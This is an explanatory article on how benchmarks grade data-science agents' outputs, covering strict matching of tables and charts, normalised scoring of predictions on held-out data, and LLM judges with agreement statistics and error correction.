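# Grading the open-ended outputs of data-science agents by strict matching, held-out metrics and language-model judges

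## What data-science agents produce and how it is graded

A data-science agent is a language model that writes and runs code to complete a task with data. It takes a request in ordinary language, inspects the files, writes Python or SQL (the usual language for querying databases), runs the code, reads the result or error message, and continues until it has something to return. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) described this cycle in *Benchmarking Data Science Agents* when the tools were still new, with ChatGPT's Code Interpreter as one example.

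Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each answer. The rule is the hard part, because a grader (the program, model or person that produces the score) that works well on one kind of output can be useless on another. An agent may return a number, a table, a chart, a file of predictions or several pages of prose.

### One task, three outputs

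Suppose a chain of bicycle shops gives an agent a file of orders and a file of customers. The chain asks for a table of last year's sales by city, a file with the probability that each of 2,000 customers will leave within six months (called churn), and a paragraph of findings for the managers.

The sales table looks easy to grade. An analyst at the chain has already calculated the totals, so her table can serve as the reference, the correct answer that a grader compares with the agent's. It lists €412,300 for Lyon, €351,750 for Turin and €268,900 for Porto. A short program can look up each city in the agent's table and compare the figures. If the agent has €421,300 for Lyon, its table is wrong, even if it is well laid out.

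That program could not grade the churn file. Two competent analysts will build different models and give the same customer, say, a 31% and a 38% chance of leaving, and nobody would want to fail one of them for not matching the other. If the data are a few years old, though, the benchmark's builders know which customers left. They can hide those outcomes from the agent and score its predictions against them. A raw score means little on its own, because if 8% of customers leave, a file predicting that everybody stays is right about 92% of them.

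A written paragraph has no cells to look up and no later event to check it against. Suppose the analyst's reference paragraph attributes an autumn fall in Turin's sales to regular buyers who stopped ordering after a price rise. One agent might write that the drop in Turin comes almost entirely from returning customers and begins the week prices went up, which is much the same finding in different words. Another might reuse nearly every word of the reference but replace Turin with Porto. Only a reader can tell that the first answer matches the reference and the second doesn't, and a benchmark with hundreds of tasks can seldom afford human readers for every new agent.

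### Three ways of grading

Strict matching suits the sales table. The grader extracts the elements that the task constrains, such as the required columns or a final number, and gives credit only if they equal the reference or, sometimes, fall within a set numerical tolerance of it. DA-Code and InfiAgent-DABench, two widely used benchmarks, grade most of their tasks by strict matching. The 2026 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, also used this method. *A Design Space for Data Agents* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in the competition worked through tables, documents and videos but had to return complete tabular results for deterministic evaluation.

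For the churn file, the grader computes a standard measure of predictive quality on held-out labels, the true outcomes the agent never saw. Because that measure differs from task to task, benchmarks commonly rescale it so that a simple baseline scores zero, a strong reference solution gets full marks, and results in between get partial credit. DSBench scores its modelling tasks, which come from the competition site Kaggle, relative to a baseline and a best performance.

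When an agent's output is a written paragraph, the usual substitute for a human reader is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade. The prompt may include a human solution for the judge to compare with the agent's answer, as in DSBench's data-analysis questions. Or it may include a rubric, a list of criteria with points, which the judge applies one by one. A judge can recognise a finding expressed in unfamiliar words, but it can also make kinds of mistakes that a program comparing two numbers cannot.

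How common each method is depends on where one looks. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) surveys systems and benchmarks for answering questions from tables, and classifies the graders of 23 benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks use more than one grader, so the counts below add up to more than 23.

| Method | What the grader does | Benchmarks using it |
|---|---|---|
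| Exact matching | Tests the output for equality with a reference | 14 |
| Similarity matching | Measures how close the output comes to a reference | 10 |
| LLM judge | Prompts a model with a reference, instructions or criteria | 5 |
| Checks of the process | Compares steps or components of the analysis with requirements | 4 |
| Programmatic checks | Runs test cases written for the individual task | 2 |
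| Human evaluation | Asks annotators to rate the output | 1 |

Held-out scoring has no separate row because the survey covers insights, and it treats a trained model as a means to an insight rather than an insight itself. Relative performance scores are grouped under similarity. A survey of machine-learning competitions would give held-out scoring far more room. Still, it is striking that exact matching dominates in a field whose questions so often have more than one good answer.

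### Several defensible answers

A task is open-ended when it has several defensible answers. This can happen for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The mildest is variety in presentation, where the agent has the right content but writes it differently from the reference. The survey by Gomm and colleagues gives the example of "16€" where the reference has "16.00". Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, found that one evaluation suite's default scorer counts "0.20" as a mismatch for "0.2". Cleaning up both answers before comparing them can remove these differences, but format is sometimes part of the task. Zhang and colleagues call a nearly correct result with a fault of form a "presentation error", and one of their examples is an agent that leaves a column name uncapitalised when the instructions ask for capitals. Whether that deserves a zero depends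 on whether another program will read the column.

When the task itself is ambiguous, two correct answers can differ in content. "Sales by city" might mean the city of the shop or the city of the customer, with or without tax, before or after refunds. Each reading produces a different table, and the analyst's reference contains only one. Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, use the example "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" To answer it, a system must choose a mean or a median, which months count as summer, and which years to include. They call a query unambiguous if the user's wording, together with near-universal convention, leaves exactly one combination of procedure and data. They argue that only such queries can test whether a system computes correctly.

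They then classified the queries in 15 datasets, using a language model that they had checked against expert annotators. Only a small fraction of the queries were unambiguous, and the share was especially low in DA-Code and the InfiAgent-DABench question set. The later survey by Gomm and colleagues applied the same procedure to the benchmarks it covered and found that, in all but two, more than half of the inputs were insufficiently specified. Under strict matching, an agent's score on such questions depends both on how well it analyzes the data and on whether it happens to guess what the question's author meant. A benchmark could accept a match with any of several reference answers, but none in the survey does this with exact matching.

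Even a carefully worded question can produce conflicting answers, because analysts may choose different methods. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left the rest of the analysis to them. They did 4,946 runs using three datasets, four language models and five sets of instructions. Another model audited every run for validity, and 3,303 passed. One question was whether people who watch more television news show a tighter link between their ideology and their positions on policy. Estimates from the runs that passed ranged from negative to positive. The agents had chosen different control variables, regression methods and ways of pooling survey years.

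Some of this spread came from the experimenters, who told certain agents to look for support for the hypothesis. Moving from the most sceptical instructions to the most confirmation-seeking ones raised the share of runs that supported it by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Passing an audit by a language model does not prove that an analysis is sound. Human analysts also disagree in this way, even when nobody tells them what to look for. In a well-known study cited by Bertran and colleagues, 29 teams analysed whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) similarly reports that agents with opposite prior beliefs often drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

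In the bicycle chain example, the analyst's explanation of the drop in Turin is therefore one possible reading of the evidence, and a grader that accepts no other will fail some good work.

### The human solution as a yardstick

Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025) build a broader criticism on this point in *Measuring Data Science Automation*, a survey of benchmarks for data-science assistants and agents. They borrow a scale from research on technology in education. At the lowest level, substitution, a machine does what a person did and the task stays the same. At higher levels, the technology changes the task or replaces it with another. They give the example of a robot lamplighter that carries a ladder and climbs lampposts. It would have done well on a test of lighting gas lamps, but electric street lighting made both the robot and the test pointless. Similarly, a language model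 that can take in a large table directly may not need the charts that a human analyst draws to explore it.

A benchmark that scores closeness to a human solution therefore measures how well the agent can replace that human, and it can penalise an agent for finding a better method. Testini and colleagues place DA-Code, InfiAgent-DABench and DSBench mostly in this group. They prefer evaluations that set a broad objective and reward any method that achieves it. In one they cite, a model constructs new features for a dataset, and the score depends on how much these reduce a predictive model's error compared with the untransformed data, with no human-made features used as a reference.

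The criticism is sound but applies unevenly. When the question allows only one answer, as a request for a fully specified sales table does, comparing outputs doesn't penalise an unusual method, because the grader checks only the result. Scoring predictions against hidden outcomes allows even more freedom, since whether a customer left doesn't depend on the model that predicted it. The criticism applies most strongly when the reference records someone's choices, as a paragraph of findings does, or when the grader compares the agent's code or steps with a person's. Rewarding originality in those cases requires giving the grader more discretion, which leaves more room for error.

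### When the grader is wrong

Identifying a grader's errors requires a more reliable verdict than the grader's own. Zheng and Hsu distinguish the grade an automated grader gives from whether the agent's answer agrees with the reference, which a person establishes by reading the full output. A false negative is a correct output that the grader rejects, and a false positive is a wrong output that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts.

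Suppose 100 agents each write the paragraph for the bicycle chain, and careful human readers and an LLM judge both grade all 100.

| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Judge rejects | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge's precision is 48/52, or 92%, and its recall is 48/60, or 80%. It agrees with the people on 84 of the 100 paragraphs. That figure flatters it, because two graders who tossed coins would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

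κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two graders would reach if each kept its overall acceptance rate but gave verdicts independently of the other. Here both would accept with probability 0.52 × 0.60 = 0.312 and both would reject with probability 0.48 × 0.40 = 0.192, for a total of 0.504. So κ = (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Conventional labels for the values in between vary by author. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (Silveira and Siqueira, 2022) compares scales, and 0.68 counts as "substantial" on one, "good" on another and "intermediate to good" on a third.

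Kappa needs careful interpretation when nearly all outputs get the same verdict, as happens when a task is so hard that few agents solve it. If people accept only 5 of 100 paragraphs and the judge also accepts 5, of which 2 are the same, they agree on 94 paragraphs. Yet kappa drops to 0.37, because the agreement expected by chance is 0.905. Silveira and Siqueira, who computed a range of agreement coefficients for more than a million two-by-two tables, conclude that kappa is problematic on lopsided ones and recommend alternatives. One is Holley and Guilford's G, the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. It is 0.68 for the first set of verdicts, the same as kappa, and 0.88 for this one, which is generous for a judge that missed three of the five good paragraphs. The four counts (2 paragraphs accepted by both, 3 by people only, 3 by the judge only and 92 by neither) are more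 informative than either coefficient.

A grader's errors also carry over into the agent's score. In the table above, people accept 60% of the paragraphs and the judge reports 52%. Had the judge made no false positives, it would have reported 48%, which is simply its recall times the true accuracy. Any recall below 100% pulls the score down, and false positives push it back up. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, put both effects into one expression:

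measured accuracy = recall × true accuracy + false-positive rate × (1 − true accuracy)

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, here 4 out of 40, or 10%. This judge's errors raise the scores of weak agents and lower those of strong ones, which narrows the gap between them. An agent whose true accuracy is 20% would score 24% on average, and one whose true accuracy is 90% would score 73%.

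If the two error rates are known, the expression can be solved for the true success rate. For the table, this gives (0.52 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 60%. In practice, evaluators must estimate the error rates from outputs that people have also graded, which adds uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where the judge has 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, bringing the confidence interval under ten percentage points takes about 200 human-graded outputs, even with unlimited test questions.

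The correction can also make comparisons between agents worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that applying one set of error rates to several models systematically biases the results when the judge's real error rates differ between them. Suppose a second agent is right 55% of the time but writes in a style that is easier for the judge to process, so that the judge's recall for this agent is 95%. It scores about 57%, ahead of the better agent's 52%. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on the better agent raises the weaker agent to 67% and the better one to 60%, which widens the gap from about 5 points to about 7.

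## How strict matching scores tables, charts and short answers

Most of the design work in strict matching is finding the right parts of the output to compare, since the comparison itself is one line of code. DA-Code shows this because its tasks end in tables, databases, charts and short texts.

*DA-Code* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) draws its 500 tasks from real analysis projects. The average task comes with 5.7 files, and the annotators' solutions average 85 lines of code. An agent can earn partial credit on the 100 tasks that require predictions or clusters. On the other 400, it must clean, load or explore data, and it scores either 1 or 0 on each.

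### Tables and text

Every DA-Code task has a configuration that lists the output files to check, the metric and any options. If the output is a table, the grader picks out the columns that the task asked for and leaves the rest alone. Let M be these columns in the reference and M′ the same columns in the agent's file. Then:

score = 1 if M′ = M, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the bicycle chain's agent adds a column with the number of orders to its table of sales by city. It loses no points for the extra column, because the task didn't ask for it. But if the total for Lyon is wrong, the agent scores 0, the same as if it had returned no table.

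Column names can matter as much as the numbers. In one run that Huang and colleagues show, GPT-4 had to count the pull requests (proposed code changes) that two programmers, "soc" and "xeno-by", made each year, and enter the counts in a template. Its first complete file had the counts under "soc_y" and "xeno-by_y", next to columns of zeros called "soc_x" and "xeno-by_x". A program looking for a column called "soc" would not have found one. GPT-4 then read the file back and wrote code to rename the columns.

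For text, a script parses the answer into JSON, a format of named fields and values, and the grader then applies the same rule it uses for tables. A sentence saying that Lyon had the highest sales, at €412,300, becomes one field for the city and another for the amount. Anything else the agent wrote, including its reasons, has no effect on the score.

### Charts

Two charts can show the same data and differ in every pixel, so comparing images is an unreliable way to grade them. Huang and colleagues also rejected two common alternatives. Judging a chart from the code that drew it can be inaccurate, and vision-language models, which can read images, were expensive and poor at scoring charts.

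Their solution is to recover the chart's contents while the code is running. The grader finds the agent's plotting script, inserts a script of its own and runs the combined program. The inserted script records the plotted numbers, D′, and the chart's settings, such as its title, colours and axis labels. From these the grader keeps only the settings that the instruction specified, I′, and compares both with the reference:

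score = 1 if D′ = D and I′ = I, and 0 otherwise

The paper's example is a bar chart of the number of cats and dogs in each of five groups. An agent could get all ten bar heights right but write "Cats" in the legend where the instruction says "Cat".

| Setting | Instruction | Agent's chart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Comparison of Animal Counts in the Group | Same | Match |
| Bar colours | Blue and orange | Same | Match |
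| Horizontal axis label | Group | Same | Match |
| Names along the horizontal axis | The group names | Same | Match |
| Vertical axis label | Count | Same | Match |
| Legend title | Animal | Same | Match |
| Legend labels | Cat, Dog | Cats, Dog | No match |
| Figure size | Not specified | Any | Not compared |
| Numbers along the vertical axis | Not specified | Any | Not compared |

The data match (D′ = D), and so do six of the seven required settings. But the seventh differs by one letter, so I′ ≠ I and the score is 0 instead of 1. Doubling the figure's width would not have lowered the score. The paper's own illustration of the finished chart has a lowercase "g" in the title's last word, where the instruction has a capital, so a case-sensitive comparison would fail that chart too.

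If the instruction doesn't specify the order of the data, the grader sorts both sets of numbers before comparing them, and if it doesn't specify the scale, the grader rescales them. An agent can then plot its bars from largest to smallest, or show thousands of euros instead of euros, without penalty. But sorting can hide errors. Suppose Group 1 has 12 cats and Group 2 has 7, and an agent's chart swaps the two values. The sorted heights and the axis labels still match the reference, so the wrong chart gets full marks unless the grader keeps each height paired with its group.

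### Questions written to have one answer

In *InfiAgent-DABench*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) changed the questions so that a simple grader could score the answers. GPT-4 wrote open-ended questions about 52 data files, then added constraints that fix the method and a required answer format. They had considered having GPT-4 judge open-ended answers, but in a pilot its ratings agreed with experts' only about 67% of the time. They left out charts because a question about a chart can hardly have a closed answer.

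One of the 257 public questions concerns passengers on the Titanic. The agent must add two columns to get each passenger's family size, then correlate that with the fare. The constraints require the Pearson coefficient and rule out further data cleaning. The answer format is "@correlation_coefficient[r_value]", where r_value is a number with two decimal places. A pattern search extracts whatever is in the brackets, and the grader checks whether it equals the reference, 0.21.

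Even on this question, rounding can make a correct calculation fail. In the paper's sample run, the agent calculated 0.20510 and reported "approximately 0.205". The full figure rounds to 0.21. The reported figure is halfway between 0.20 and 0.21, and Python's built-in function rounds it to 0.2, which would fail. In this run the final answer was 0.21 and counted as correct.

The agent didn't put its answer into the required format itself. Most models hardly ever followed the format exactly, so Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each finished answer before matching. They tested four models with and without this step:

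| Model | Format in the original prompt | GPT-3.5 rewrites the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.8% | 79.0% |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 44.8% | 59.9% |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 18.3% | 37.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6.2% | 38.7% |

Qwen-14B scores almost three times as high as Mistral without rewriting, but slightly lower than Mistral when answers are first rewritten into the required format. This suggests that, for the weaker models, the test without rewriting measured format-following at least as much as data analysis. A manual check of 50 rewritten answers found no errors introduced by the rewriting. However, the rewriting requires a language model, and the main advantage of strict matching was that it didn't need one.

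The references also came from a language model. OpenAI's code-running assistant answered each question three times, and Hu and colleagues kept an answer only if all three runs agreed. Testini and colleagues object to using a human solution as the standard, but the standard in this benchmark is a machine's answer that people checked. Three experts reviewed the files, questions and answers. 85% of the samples passed on every criterion, and Hu and colleagues discarded the rest. Three runs of the same system can share a mistake, and some wrong references did survive.

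### All or nothing

A question can ask for several values, and an agent gets credit for the question only if all of them match. The 257 questions contain 461 of these sub-answers, with at most eight in one question. If each of k sub-answers is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them match is pᵏ. With five sub-answers, each right 90% of the time, that chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

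| Accuracy per sub-answer | Two sub-answers | Five | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 66% |

The rule therefore magnifies differences between good agents. If one agent gets 90% of sub-answers right and another gets 95%, their scores on five-part questions differ by 18 points.

Independence is a strong assumption because sub-answers usually come from the same code, so an agent that loads the wrong column will probably get them all wrong. The five-part question would have a 90% success rate if errors always coincided and 50% if they never did. Real questions are likely to fall between 59%, the rate under independence, and 90%. Since the benchmark averages only 1.8 sub-answers per question, compounding has a moderate effect on its total score. It matters more for DA-Code's larger tables, where one wrong cell makes the whole table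 count as wrong.

Requiring every part to match also compounds the grader's own mistakes. If a format quirk makes the grader reject 2% of correct values, it will reject about 15% of perfect eight-part answers. But the requirement also makes an agent less likely to pass by guessing. An agent can guess whether a difference is statistically significant and be right half the time, but it is unlikely to guess the p-value to four decimal places as well.

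*DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a suite that runs several data-science benchmarks under one interface, reports a case in which one mismatched value gave the agent zero for a whole question. The question, from InfiAgent-DABench, tells the agent to delete every passenger without a cabin number, fill in missing ages with the median, and report the number of remaining rows and the median it used. The model Qwen3-Coder answered 204 rows and a median of 28. The reference answer is 204 and 36, because its median comes from the passengers left after the deletion. Nie and colleagues class this as a failure to follow instructions, but the question asks for "the median age of all passengers", which fits 28 at least as well.

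### Correct answers that don't match

The simplest failures come from comparing numbers as text. Zheng and Hsu found that DSGym's default scorer treated "0.2" and "0.20" as different. Nie and colleagues describe their metric as exact matching with a slight numerical tolerance, under which the two should match, so a published description is not always a reliable guide to what a scorer does.

A difference in units can make an entire column fail strict matching. *ELT-Bench-Verified*, a 2026 audit of a benchmark for building data pipelines, describes a column of national growth rates that scored 0%. The agent had written 0.0441 where the reference had 4.41 (meaning 4.41%), and all 178 values were correct once multiplied by 100. The column was described only as "growth rate", which allows either form.

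Cleaning up answers before comparing them can help, but the cleaning can have bugs. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines the scorer of a legal test that asks how much tax someone owes. The scorer deletes commas and decimal points, reads the first run of digits as a whole number, and accepts anything within 10% of the reference. If the correct tax is $259,487, an agent that answers "$259,487.00" fails, because the scorer reads 25,948,700. An agent that answers "$2,594.87" passes despite being wrong by a factor of 100. When the correct tax is zero, no answer can pass. The test's own 96 reference answers earned only 92 points when run through the scorer. Running the same check on any benchmark would take almost no effort.

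Randomness creates a harder problem. One DA-Code task asks the agent to bootstrap annual rainfall data from Sheffield, which means drawing many new samples from the data, with replacement, to see how much a statistic varies. The agent must draw 10,000 samples, calculate the variance of each, sort the variances into 50 bins, and report the centre and density of each bin. The instruction sets the random seed to 42 to make the result repeatable.

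A seed fixes the stream of random numbers but not how a program uses them. An agent might first test its code on ten samples without resetting the seed, or use a different random number generator from the annotator's. Either way, its samples will contain different years. The bins normally run from the smallest variance to the largest, so their centres change too, and all 100 reported numbers can differ from the reference even though the method is right.

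A small tolerance wouldn't be enough to match this answer reliably, because correct runs differ too much. A bin that should hold 4% of the 10,000 variances will contain about 400, give or take 20, so two correct runs will typically differ there by around 7%. In a bin at the edge that should hold four variances, they will typically differ by about 70%. It would be better to ask for the standard deviation of the variances, on which two correct runs should usually agree to within a percent or two.

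Some questions have no single correct answer to match. Another DA-Code task asks what strategies electric-vehicle charging stations could use to handle many users and long sessions at popular locations and peak times. The annotators' plan is to count distinct users per garage, find the busiest days and hours, and calculate average charging times above "specific thresholds", which are not defined in the instruction. The agent's folder also contains pricing updates, user feedback and maintenance records. An agent that read these and proposed higher prices after the third hour would have answered the question sensibly, but its answer would not match anything in the annotators' table.

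This is one of 79 tasks in a category called data insights, which Huang and colleagues describe as problems without clear solutions. Tasks in other categories can be unclear too. One visualisation task calls for the "top 10 cities by sales", which could mean revenue or number of orders. The annotators' plan mentions order volumes and describes a pie chart, although the instruction specifies stacked bars.

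### Tighter questions

The most direct remedy is to remove the choices. InfiAgent-DABench does this in a question about Titanic fares by specifying the population standard deviation. Common Python tools differ on whether they calculate the population or sample version by default. For a group of 300 passengers, using the sample version would change the answer from 80.86 to about 81.00, which would be marked wrong. Nie and colleagues rechecked the benchmark by hand, dropping questions whose reference answers were missing or belonged to another question, and rewriting rounding instructions that disagreed with the reference answers. On the cleaned set, Kimi K2 scored 92.8%, GPT-4o 92.3% and GPT-5.1 89.5%. The benchmark probably no longer distinguishes between strong models, since GPT-4o, from 2024, outscored its successor from late 2025.

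Tighter wording also changes what the test measures. In one question, the agent must find which variable has the strongest correlation with countries' happiness scores, considering all other numerical variables. Claude Sonnet 4 excluded happiness rank, because it is just the score in another form, and answered GDP per capita. The reference answer is happiness rank, so the model was wrong on a literal reading of the question. But most analysts would have done the same, and a manager would have learned more from the model's answer. Similarly, the charging-station task would be easy to grade if the agent only had to name the five garages with the most users, but then it would no longer have to propose strategies.

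### Tolerances and accepted alternatives

Many newer benchmarks keep the closed questions but loosen the comparison. *CODA-BENCH* (2026) standardises rounding, spaces and capital letters in both answers before testing for equality. *DABstep* (2025), a benchmark of multi-step financial questions, cleans text answers and then also accepts near-identical ones, for example with a similarity above 0.95. This allows harmless typing errors, but it can also allow serious ones. One wrong character in a 40-character answer leaves a similarity of about 0.975, so an account number of that length with one wrong digit would be accepted at that threshold.

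Graders usually match numbers within a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference that still counts as a match. *ChartAgent* (2025) reports that the convention in question answering about charts is 5% of the reference value. It also tested thresholds from 0.1% to 15%, because a financial forecast may need more precision than an everyday question. A 5% tolerance would be far too generous for the bicycle chain, because it would accept the figure of €421,300 for Lyon, which has two digits swapped and is 2.2% too high. If the correct answer were the year 2020, a 5% tolerance would accept any year from about 1920 to 2120.

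The right tolerance thus depends on the quantity, and the person who writes the reference is best placed to set it. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) allows a numerical difference only where the reference states a tolerance, so without one, 0.12 doesn't match 0.125. It ignores trailing zeros, so 22245 matches 22245.00, unless a note in the reference requires fixed formatting. It also accepts tied items in a ranking in any order. Some unranked lists need the same treatment. An InfiAgent-DABench question quoted in *CIPHER* (2026) asks for the countries whose GDP per person was an outlier in 1982. It defines an outlier but doesn't specify an order for the countries, so a fair grader has to compare them as a set.

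A numeric tolerance can't resolve differences such as whether sales include tax, so a benchmark needs several accepted references and should give a score of 1 if the agent's table equals any of them. The request for sales by city left three two-way choices open (whose city to use, whether to include tax and how to treat refunds), which give eight possible tables. A fourth such choice would give sixteen. The grader should compare whole tables, so that an agent can't pass by including tax for Lyon and leaving it out for Porto. There are soon too many references to write by hand. A script that takes the choices as settings could generate them all, but people would still have to decide which readings are reasonable.

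Listing alternative answers is easier when they differ only in form. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) took 12 correct answers from DROP, a reading test with many numbers and dates, and rewrote them without changing their meaning. The official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%, and the score that gives partial credit for shared words fell to 77.2%. Twelve answers are too few to estimate how often correct answers lose credit this way in practice, but they support the paper's advice to publish the accepted spellings, dates and units along with the scoring rule.

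DA-Code relied mainly on human checks. Annotators reviewed one another's tasks to see whether the design, files and grading made sense. They also did red-team tests, looking for correct outputs that the grader would reject and wrong ones that it would accept. Huang and colleagues don't report how many they found, and the charging-station question is still among their published examples. *Counsel* (2026), a study of how well automated judges assess agents, later inspected the benchmark by hand and used only data insights and data manipulation, which it considered the most reliable and consistent parts. These contain 152 tasks in the original benchmark, and the study ended up with 50 that agents could attempt. Including data insights is surprising, given how open some of its questions are.

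### DA-Code scores since 2024

GPT-4, the best model in the original paper, scored 30.5% overall. It scored 48.4% on the machine-learning tasks, where partial credit is possible, so its average on the 400 strictly matched tasks works out to about 26%. Yet it produced some result for 99.4% of all tasks. The score can't show how many of the rejected results were reasonable answers to a different reading of the task.

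In one of the paper's experiments, giving GPT-4 the annotators' step-by-step plan raised its score on a random subset of 100 tasks from 31.5% to 39.7%. Huang and colleagues conclude that planning is a key part of performance. But a plan also reveals how the annotator understood the question, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4 no longer having to guess what the question meant. Even with the plan, the agent failed most of the tasks, which suggests that ambiguous questions were far from its only problem.

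Scores have risen since then. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (February 2026) describes a system in which agents build and supervise other agents. On 52 of DA-Code's hard tasks, the system passed 50.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48.1% with DeepSeek-3.2, 44.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 42.3% with GPT-5. The closest comparison is GPT-4's 23.4% on hard tasks in 2024, but it is rough because the original paper had 103 of them. With GPT-4o, the new system reached 32.7%, against 21.7% for the same model in the original paper, so better organisation of the agents probably accounts for part of the improvement. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

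## How predictive models are scored on held-out data with partial credit

DA-Code gives partial credit on its 100 prediction and clustering tasks instead of requiring a strict match. As with the churn file, it scores predictions against held-out labels.

### The hidden test set

The agent receives a training file and a test file. For the bicycle chain, the training file would describe past customers and record whether each one left. The test file would describe other customers but omit the column showing whether they left, which contains the held-out labels. The agent fits a model to the training file and uses it to write one prediction for each row of the test file.

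The rows used for scoring must be new because a flexible model can memorise its training data and still predict badly on other data. The agent can't see its hidden score, so it usually sets aside some of the training data to estimate how well each attempt will do, but these estimates can mislead it. In *MLE-bench*, a benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) gave an agent up to 100 hours for each competition and graded its preferred attempt every hour. Its results sometimes got worse because it had replaced a good attempt with a weaker one.

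Kaggle often keeps the test outcomes secret even after a competition ends, so benchmark builders hold back part of the public training data to use as a test set. *DSBench* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) holds back 20% of it in each of 74 competitions. Chan and colleagues usually hold back 10%.

How benchmark designers divide the rows between training and test sets affects the difficulty. One DSBench competition asks for predictions of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The original training data cover the first 19 days of each month, and competitors had to predict the rest. If a benchmark split those 19 days at random, an agent predicting rentals at ten o'clock would often know the figures for nine and eleven. *DARE-bench* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting time series by date. Records from the same person cause a similar problem when they appear in both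 sets. For a lung-disease competition in OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, Chan and colleagues kept all of each patient's data in one set. They failed to separate speakers the same way in a speech-recognition task, which the benchmark now lists as a known issue.

The metric depends on the purpose of the predictions. Churn models are often scored by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen customer who left has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen one who stayed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so dividing every probability by ten leaves it unchanged, even though the chain would then prepare for only a tenth of the departures. Logarithmic loss would worsen, because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. For amounts such as sales, a common metric is the root mean squared error, where lower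 is better.

### DA-Code's normalised score

An AUC of 0.80 and an error of €16,000 can't be averaged. Huang and colleagues therefore convert every metric to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = min(1, max(0, (s − baseline) / (best − baseline)))

Here s is the agent's result, and "best" comes from the dataset's top solutions or the competition's top entry. The baseline depends on the kind of task.

| Task | Baseline |
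|---|---|
| Classification | Guess classes at random, in the proportions in which they occur |
| Regression | Predict the mean for every row |
| Clustering | Assign rows to clusters at random |
| Competition | The 80th-percentile result |

Suppose an agent's churn predictions have an AUC of 0.80 and the best known solution has 0.90. The agent scores (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75 if the baseline is random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.50. If the task is a competition and the baseline is 0.78, the same predictions score (0.80 − 0.78) / (0.90 − 0.78), or about 0.17, even though they are just as useful to the company.

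The paper doesn't specify whether the 80th percentile is counted from the worst result or the best. An agent must reach the top fifth of entrants to score above zero if it is counted from the worst, but only has to beat the bottom fifth if it is counted from the best. An average over both competitions and ordinary datasets is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline for each task.

A baseline that looks sensible can be too weak for its metric. In the churn example, 8% of customers leave. A baseline that guesses at random in that proportion is right for 0.92² + 0.08², or 85.3%, of customers, while a file that predicts everybody will stay is right for 92%. If the metric is accuracy and the best solution reaches 95%, that file scores (0.920 − 0.853) / (0.950 − 0.853), or about 0.69, without identifying any customer who leaves. With AUC as the metric, it would score zero, because a constant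 prediction does no better than random guessing.

The formula also works for metrics where lower values are better, because the numerator and denominator both become negative. Suppose predicting mean monthly sales gives an error of €40,000, the best solution's error is €10,000 and the agent's is €16,000. The agent's score is (16 − 40) / (10 − 40) = 0.80.

But the result depends on which of two closely related metrics the benchmark uses. The coefficient of determination, R², is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of predicting the mean. For the same predictions, R² is 1 − (16/40)² = 0.84 for the agent and 0.9375 for the best solution. The mean prediction has an R² of 0, so the agent's normalised score becomes 0.84 / 0.9375, or about 0.90. After normalisation, both metrics give the mean prediction 0 and the best solution 1, but they score results between those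 points differently.

Clustering doesn't fit the scheme as well, because it has no hidden labels. DA-Code uses the silhouette score. A row's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A customer with a = 2 and b = 5 therefore scores 0.6. The score rewards tight, well-separated clusters whether or not they are useful. An agent could get a high score by putting one extremely unusual customer in one cluster and everybody else in another, even though managers wouldn't want that segmentation.

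### What clipping discards

The max and min in the formula clip the score, so anything below the baseline becomes 0 and anything above the best result becomes 1. As a result, a missing file, an AUC of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.20 all score 0, though they are very different failures. A model with an AUC of 0.50 learned nothing useful, while one with an AUC of 0.20 learned a good deal but ranked the customers backwards, perhaps because the agent submitted the probability of staying instead of leaving. Reversing the order would give an AUC of 0.80.

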